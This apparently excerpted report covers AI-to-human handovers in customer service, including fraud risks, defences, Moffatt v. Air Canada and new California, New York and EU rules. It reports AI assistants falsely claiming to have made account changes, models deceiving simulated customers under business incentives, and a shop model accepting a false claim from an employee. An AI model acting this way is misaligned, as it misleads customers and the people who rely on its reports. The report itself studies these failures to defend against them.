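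These attackers wanted access to company systems, and the people they deceived weren't taking over conversations from an assistant. But the cases still show that a person who can reset a password can be a weak point. Norman noted that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker had "only to be lucky once". If each of them had a one in 50,000 chance of being fooled, an attacker who tried everyone would have a 63 per cent chance of fooling at least one.

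If human agents are easier to fool than the assistant, a dishonest customer will ask for one at once. A retailer therefore has to apply the same checks to requests handled by the assistant and its human agents. After attacks on retailers, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Incidents impacting retailers*, which advised organisations to review how their help desks confirm who someone is before resetting a password.

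### When a summary turns a claim into a fact

The assistant can make the human agent easier to fool. Suppose a customer falsely says another employee has approved her refund, and the assistant's summary reads "Refund approved, not yet paid". The agent might have questioned the claim if the customer had made it directly, but the summary looks like the retailer's own record. If this raises the chance of fooling the agent from 5 to 30 per cent, the customer's total chance rises from 11 to 34 per cent.

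Similarly, during a vote in Project Vend to name the chief executive model, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for one name. The shopkeeping model accepted this and, after further confusion, announced that a staff member had been elected as the real chief executive. The people running the project had to step in.

Labelling each statement with its source would keep a customer's unchecked claim from looking like a fact. The summary of the false refund request would then read "Customer, not checked: another employee approved the refund" and "Payment system: no approval recorded". The second line has to come from the retailer's own systems, because the assistant can also make false claims. In the account tests, Ministral 8B told 20 per cent of verified customers that it had made a change when it hadn't.

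Neither Basta and colleagues nor Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested human agents, so their results can't show how much labeling sources would help those agents. A retailer could find out by giving its staff the same invented cases with and without the labels and counting how many false claims they approve in each condition.

### Floods of false requests

A firm that hands over every doubtful request also gives dishonest customers a way to exhaust its staff. Even a few extra handovers can make the queue much longer when agents are busy, and tired staff may check less carefully. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *CISA Partners Release Advisory on Scattered Spider* (2025) notes that repeated security prompts can wear employees down until they accept one.

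Software could make it very easy to flood a service with messages. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents advertised goods, made offers and closed deals for their owners without asking for approval. Honest customers may use similar software to pursue refunds, so a large number of messages isn't proof of fraud.

A flood of requests is most dangerous if the assistant responds to the longer queue by deciding more cases itself, because it may then approve the doubtful requests that staff were supposed to check. The retailer should keep sending those requests to staff however long the queue gets, and hold the payment until a person is free. It could also limit each account to one open dispute at a time, so that customers can't take more places in the queue by sending more requests.

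### When the assistant discourages a handover

An assistant might lie to a customer by saying that nobody is available or that a person would give her the same answer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested a related form of dishonesty in 18 models. Each model first answered a neutral question to show that it knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund to her card. It then served a simulated customer, with instructions that included a business reason to deny the claim but didn't tell it to lie.

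The models made false claims in about a quarter of these cases on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in more than half. When the instructions told the models to deny the claim and give a false explanation, the average rose to about 69 per cent.

The test didn't cover requests for a person, but a containment target could give an assistant a similar reason to mislead customers. A retailer that puts such a target in its assistant's instructions should check what the assistant tells customers who ask for a human agent. The retailer could have test customers ask for one with and without the target in the instructions, then compare the answers with its staffing records.

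Customers can't be relied on to notice when an assistant lies. Among the 11 models that lied most, simulated customers who started out distrustful caught 72 per cent of the lies, while trusting ones caught 32 per cent. The researchers programmed how trust affected checking, so the exact figures may not apply to real people. The assistant would have fewer chances to mislead customers if a button connected them to a person without going through the model, and if the waiting time came directly from the queue.

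### Which defences should a firm use?

| Defence | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the assistant's authority | Caps the loss if the assistant gives in | Many small claims, unless the limit covers their total |
| Identity check outside the chat | Keeps strangers out of an account | A verified customer who lies about her own order |
| Marked sources in summaries | Shows staff which claims nobody has checked | Claims that staff accept without reading the labels |
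| Handover trigger in separate software | Ends repeated attempts on the assistant | A customer with several accounts |

A firm should start with limits and identity checks, because they still work when someone has fooled the assistant. Suppose the retailer lets its assistant refund up to $50 at a time, and each attempt to trick it has a 2 per cent chance of success. On average, 100 attempts would succeed twice and cost the retailer $100. A monthly limit of $50 per account would halve that. The payment software should enforce the limit, since a customer might persuade the model to ignore an instruction. The assistant could still promise a larger refund than it can issue, and the retailer may be liable for that promise.

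Human agents must follow identity checks too. If an agent can waive a check, an impostor can get past it by persuading the agent.

Software can also check each action against the firm's policy before carrying it out. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two such checks, fixed rules and a second language model. The fixed rules cut the average failure rate from 39 to 31 per cent, and the second model cut it to 30. They also used a score that credits a model for refusing a forbidden request only to the extent that it can handle similar legitimate ones. The average score rose from 55 to 63 per cent with fixed rules but only to 57 with the second model, so the rules did less harm to ordinary service. If the second model's check broke down, the action went through. A retailer should instead hold the action and call a person.

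Neither method stopped most of the failures, so a limit on attempts is still useful. Unlike the counter of clarifying questions that Wu and colleagues describe, a count of refused refunds should continue when the customer changes the subject or opens a new chat, and nothing the customer or the assistant writes should reset it.

The boots customer could set off the same trigger by insisting three times that she is right. The trigger should therefore bring in someone who can look at her photographs, without locking her account or labelling her a fraudster.

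## Who is accountable, and what does the law require?

In the best-known ruling on the question, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Inside a firm, though, the human agent who took over a failed conversation can easily get the blame. From January 2027, California will require large firms to offer customers a way to ask for a person. New York City has proposed a similar rule, and the EU has a narrower right that covers financial services.

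### The airline that blamed its chatbot

After his grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The website's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for a lower bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the lower fare within days. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a C$200 coupon.

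In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

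Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation by showing that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The two flights would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

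On the day of the death, Moffatt also spoke by telephone to a human agent at Air Canada, who said the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the agent mentioned applying after the trip. If the agent had been able to see the chat, Air Canada could have corrected the mistake before Moffatt bought the return ticket five days later.

### How far the ruling reaches

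The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, doesn't bind any court. Hedley (2024), a law academic, calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, but expects many similar cases. Sookman (2024) describes it as a small step from earlier law, which dealt with automated tools that followed a fixed program.

Air Canada also defended itself badly. It didn't explain why it shouldn't be liable for its chatbot, and it relied on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal. Another firm might do better if it submits its terms.

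Courts reached different results in two later cases about general chatbots. In 2025, a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that its answers could be wrong. The same year, a court in Hamburg provisionally barred xAI from repeating a false statement that its chatbot Grok had made about a campaign group, and treated the statement as the company's own. Neither case involved customer service. A shop invites customers to act on its assistant's answers, so a general warning would probably protect it less than it protected OpenAI.

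The reasoning in Moffatt also doesn't cover every wrongly promised refund. Damages put the customer where she would have been if nobody had misled her. Suppose the shop's assistant had wrongly promised the boots customer her €50, and a human agent then refused it. She had already bought and returned the boots, so the promise didn't lead her to spend anything. She would need a different argument, such as that the shop had agreed to settle the dispute. A customer who tricked the assistant into a promise would also struggle to show that she reasonably relied on it.

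Liability is still a reason to hand over slightly more often. If one in every 100 customers who get a wrong answer from the US retailer in the cost example later wins $800, the average cost of an error rises from $40 to $48, and the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.73. The increase is small because few people will pursue a few hundred dollars for 15 months, as Moffatt did. The calculation also assumes that mistakes by human agents cost the retailer just as much, since a firm is usually liable for its employees' mistakes too.

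### Who takes the blame inside the firm?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by putting the blame on the nearest human.

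One of Elish's examples was a handover. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings, and they stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argued that focusing on these mistakes drew attention away from the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

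A human agent who takes over a failing chat can be in a similar position on a much smaller scale. Suppose the assistant has told a customer three times that her refund is on its way, but the payment has failed. The agent is already handling three other chats and can approve refunds of up to $25, but the customer is owed $90. The customer gives a rating of 1 out of 5, and the firm's software records it under the agent's name, even though the $25 limit was set by a manager who doesn't appear in the conversation.

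Even a fair-looking comparison between agents can shift blame in this way. Suppose two equally good agents average 4.0 for ordinary chats and 3.1 for late handovers, a gap close to the one Wang and colleagues found at Alibaba. If late handovers make up 40 per cent of one agent's work and 10 per cent of the other's, their overall averages are 3.64 and 3.91. The firm could easily mistake this for a difference in skill, so it should compare agents only on similar conversations.

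The idea of a crumple zone doesn't excuse everything an agent does. An agent who could see the failed payment, had time to deal with it and had the power to pay is responsible for sending the customer away. The customer's legal claim would normally still be against the firm, but the agent risks losing a bonus, a good shift or the job.

A firm may also be tempted to put a person in the conversation mainly so that somebody can take the blame. Colorado law will partly address this. According to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026), a law that takes effect there in January 2027 lets people request "meaningful" human review of certain automated decisions, by a trained person who can overturn them. The law covers important matters such as credit, housing and insurance, so it wouldn't help most customers with a refund dispute, but firms could use the same test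 for their own handovers.

### What should a handover record contain?

To assign responsibility fairly, a firm needs to know what each party knew and could do at the time. For the boots dispute, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who or what decided to hand over | The shop's rule that only staff decide disputed deductions |
| The signal, with the time | Customer rejected the explanation at 14:02 |
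| What the assistant promised or paid | No refund promised; told her to expect a colleague in about four minutes |
| What the human agent saw | The chat, four photographs and the warehouse's note |
| What the human agent could change | Refunds up to €100, including deductions by the warehouse |
| What the human agent decided, and why | Refunded €50 because the marks didn't match |

The record should also show how busy the agent was. A log showing that the agent opened a 40-message transcript proves little if they had 20 seconds to read it and three other customers waiting.

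When the assistant keeps a conversation, the firm should still record the assistant's confidence, its version and the handover threshold at that moment. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether a handover was missed because the assistant misjudged the case or because a manager had lowered the threshold in response to a long queue. The firm should also record who approved each change to the threshold.

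Missing records weakened Air Canada's case. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Without it, the case might have depended on one person's memory, so firms should let customers download their conversations.

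### California's 15-minute rule

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026 (Newsroom America, *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). The final text applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual US revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026).

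During its regular business hours, such a firm must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it offers customer service. A typed or spoken request that the system understands is enough. The firm must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a human agent within 15 minutes
- give her a specific time, within one business day, when an agent will contact her.

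Once an agent has joined, the firm must try not to keep the customer waiting more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. It must not present a chatbot as a human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

Firms must make a good-faith effort to meet the time limits, but the law does not require them to succeed every time. A firm meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. In the queue example, when the retailer hands over 23 per cent of conversations, the average wait is 4 minutes and 17 seconds, but about 6 per cent of customers in the queue, or around 13 people an hour, wait more than 15 minutes. If all of them had asked for a person and the law required firms to meet the limits every time, the retailer would have an acceptable average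 wait but still break the law about 13 times an hour.

Under the law, the retailer could offer an appointment to anyone whose expected wait is longer than 15 minutes. Someone who asks on Friday afternoon might then not hear from an agent until Monday.

The law has many exceptions:

- Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour.
- Requests by email, web form or voicemail don't start the 15-minute clock.
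- Services with a free option are outside the law, even if customers can pay for an upgrade.
- Hospitals, credit reporting agencies and lines used only for business customers are exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with the state regulator's own rules.
- Emergencies, network failures and other events outside a firm's control excuse it from the requirements.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who can't reach a person can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text is unclear about whether 13 customers who wait too long count as 13 violations or one. For a firm with revenue of $500 million, how violations are counted will probably determine whether the penalties matter.

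A firm will also have to be careful with rules that deliberately delay handovers. In California, the 15 minutes start at the first request, so an assistant that waited for the fourth, as in Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, would use up part of that time, and a prosecutor might well doubt the firm's good faith.

### New York City's proposal

New York City proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that companies would have to disclose that a system is automated and let customers talk to a person. The system would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner", without repeatedly sending people to useless menus or giving them irrelevant or incorrect information.

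The proposal would cover companies of any size that do business in the city, and any system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating, including old-fashioned telephone menus. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* adds that failing to disclose the automation at the start would count as a deceptive trade practice. The fines would be much smaller than California's, at $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one.

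The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. The proposal has no fixed start date, and companies would get a transition period after it took effect.

The duty to give relevant and correct help is the most ambitious part of New York's proposed rule. California's law regulates how a customer reaches a person but not the quality of the chatbot's answers. New York's rule could apply when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, even if the customer never asks for a person. This duty would be harder to enforce than a limit on waiting time, because an inspector would have to understand the customer's problem to decide whether an answer was correct.

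### What does EU law require?

In July 2026, Ireland's Newstalk reported that shoppers would soon have a right to human help under new EU rules. Wilson writes in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing them. The department's role suggests that the rules come from Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, but this isn't certain. EU countries had to apply the directive from 19 June 2026.

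If that is the source, the right is much narrower than the headline. The directive covers services such as loans, insurance, investments and payment accounts. If a provider uses online tools such as chatbots, a customer can request and obtain human intervention before signing a contract, and afterwards in justified cases. The right is part of the provider's duty to explain the contract adequately. It doesn't guarantee a telephone call, and it wouldn't help someone whose shop had deducted €50 for worn soles.

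A customer whose bank account has been hacked already has a contract, so she would have to rely on the phrase "justified cases". Theft from her account would presumably qualify. But the right concerns explanations, so a bank could argue that it doesn't cover every request for help with an existing account.

Two other EU rules apply more widely. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision about a small refund probably isn't significant enough. The Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to give customers a way to reach them quickly and communicate efficiently.

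The Court of Justice interpreted that requirement in 2019, after a German consumer association objected that Amazon didn't display a telephone number. According to Unless' *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, the Court ruled that a trader could use other means, such as online chat or a callback, if customers could find them easily and use them to communicate quickly and efficiently. Unless, which sells customer service software, concludes that a good chatbot can meet this test. That goes further than the ruling, which mentioned online chat but didn't decide whether an AI system alone could answer customers.

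The EU later changed the directive, and sellers have had to give customers both a telephone number and an email address since May 2022. Chat can add to these but no longer replace them. This makes it harder for a shop to rely on a chatbot alone, although the directive doesn't say a human must answer the telephone.

The EU may later introduce a general right to reach a person. According to Unless, the European Commission's own review found no such right across all sectors, and the Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act on online consumer protection. As of October 2026, it had not published the proposal.

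### Is a right to a person worth its cost?

Elliott argues for a general right to reach a person, using the case of Amy Pollick. Hackers had emptied her PayPal account, and the company's assistant said that it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a human. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the offer. Laws in several US states require a person to review a refusal to pay for surgery, but no similar law covered Pollick's loss of $125. In 2024, the White House announced that a federal agency would start writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing one button, but the agency never proposed the rule.

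Firms answer that the cost will fall on customers. Suppose someone wants a delivery date, and the retailer's assistant is 95 per cent likely to get it right. Keeping her with the assistant costs the retailer $2 on average and a handover costs $12, so honouring her request for a person costs an extra $10. If refusing would annoy her as much as in the discount code example, which valued the annoyance at $6, the net difference is only $4. But she also takes a place in the queue from somebody with a harder problem.

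The lawyer Alexei Klestoff predicts that laws like New York City's proposed customer service chatbot law won't stop firms from automating, but that firms will need more workforce planning and will probably save less money (Davy, 2026, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*).

California's lawmakers changed their chatbot bill a lot in response to many objections. In January, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) described the original bill as requiring a live representative within five minutes. The Reason Foundation called the time limits too rigid in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). In June, the state's chamber of commerce and 18 other business groups opposed a later draft in a letter (CalChamber, 2026). The same month, the California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded similar complaints from internet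 companies in *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026).

| Objection | The law as signed |
|---|---|
| Five minutes is too short | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Online firms would have to open telephone lines | A firm without one needn't start one if customers can promptly reach a person in another way |
| Free apps can't afford human support | Services with a free option are outside the law |
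| Firms can't control power cuts or network failures | The text names both as excuses |
| The chatbot should be allowed to try first | The customer can ask for a person at any point |
| It is unclear whether any live agent counts | Still unclear |

CalChamber also warned that fixed time limits would push agents to hurry and would stop firms from dealing with fraud and emergencies first. The appointment option addresses much of this, because a firm can take urgent cases first and book the rest for later in the day, without staffing every hour for peak demand. The pressure to hurry is a more serious worry, since an agent facing a time limit may cut one conversation short to start the next.

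The law's greatest weakness may be that it doesn't require agents to be able to solve the customer's problem. It defines an agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support. A firm could therefore connect everyone within 15 minutes to a few people who can only apologise and take a message. The one-hour limit on total waiting, which includes queues for escalation, makes this tactic less attractive. But the agents would be in a moral crumple zone, facing every angry customer with no power to help.

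Supporters of the bill have their own interests. A union of communications workers sponsored it, and human customer service provides jobs for the union's members. The committee's analysis quotes a survey of 594 consumers in which 81 per cent said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Fewer than three in ten said they would wait more than five minutes, so many would have given up long before California's 15 minutes were over. The survey came from a company writing about its own market, and people may wait longer when they have a real problem.

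### What about people who don't ask?

A right to speak to a person on request does little for customers whose need for one is hardest to notice. In Moffatt, the chatbot's answer was wrong but clear and polite, so the customer had no reason to ask for a person, and California's law wouldn't have changed the conversation.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant keeps 100 conversations it should have handed to a person. In 40 of them, the customer notices the problem and asks for a person. In 25, she notices but leaves because she is tired, in a hurry or unaware that she can ask. In the other 35, she believes the wrong answer. With any similar split, a right to a person on request would reach fewer than half of the missed handovers. Displaying the option more clearly could help some of the 25 customers who leave, but not the 35 who don't notice a problem.

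New York's proposal might reach further. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes it as requiring a quick connection to a human agent if a chatbot can't fulfil a request. That duty would apply even if the customer doesn't know her rights. But the firm has to detect the chatbot's failure first, and assistants often miss the errors they make with confidence.

A right to a human agent on request could even make things worse for customers who don't ask for one. Suppose the retailer's 40 agents take 200 handovers an hour, 60 requested by customers and 140 started by the assistant. If a new law brings 50 more requests an hour and the retailer hires nobody, it can return to its old waiting times only by cutting the assistant's handovers to 90. The retailer has a reason to make that cut, since only requests carry a legal deadline. Confident customers would then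 reach a person sooner at the expense of those who are confused, embarrassed or unaware that anything is wrong.

Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring large firms to check a random sample of the conversations their assistants didn't pass to a person, and to publish how often they should have done so. Counting only customers who asked for a person would miss those who needed one but didn't ask. A firm can do these checks and publish the results before any law requires it, and in a case like Moffatt's, the sample would be evidence that the firm had taken care to check its assistant's answers.
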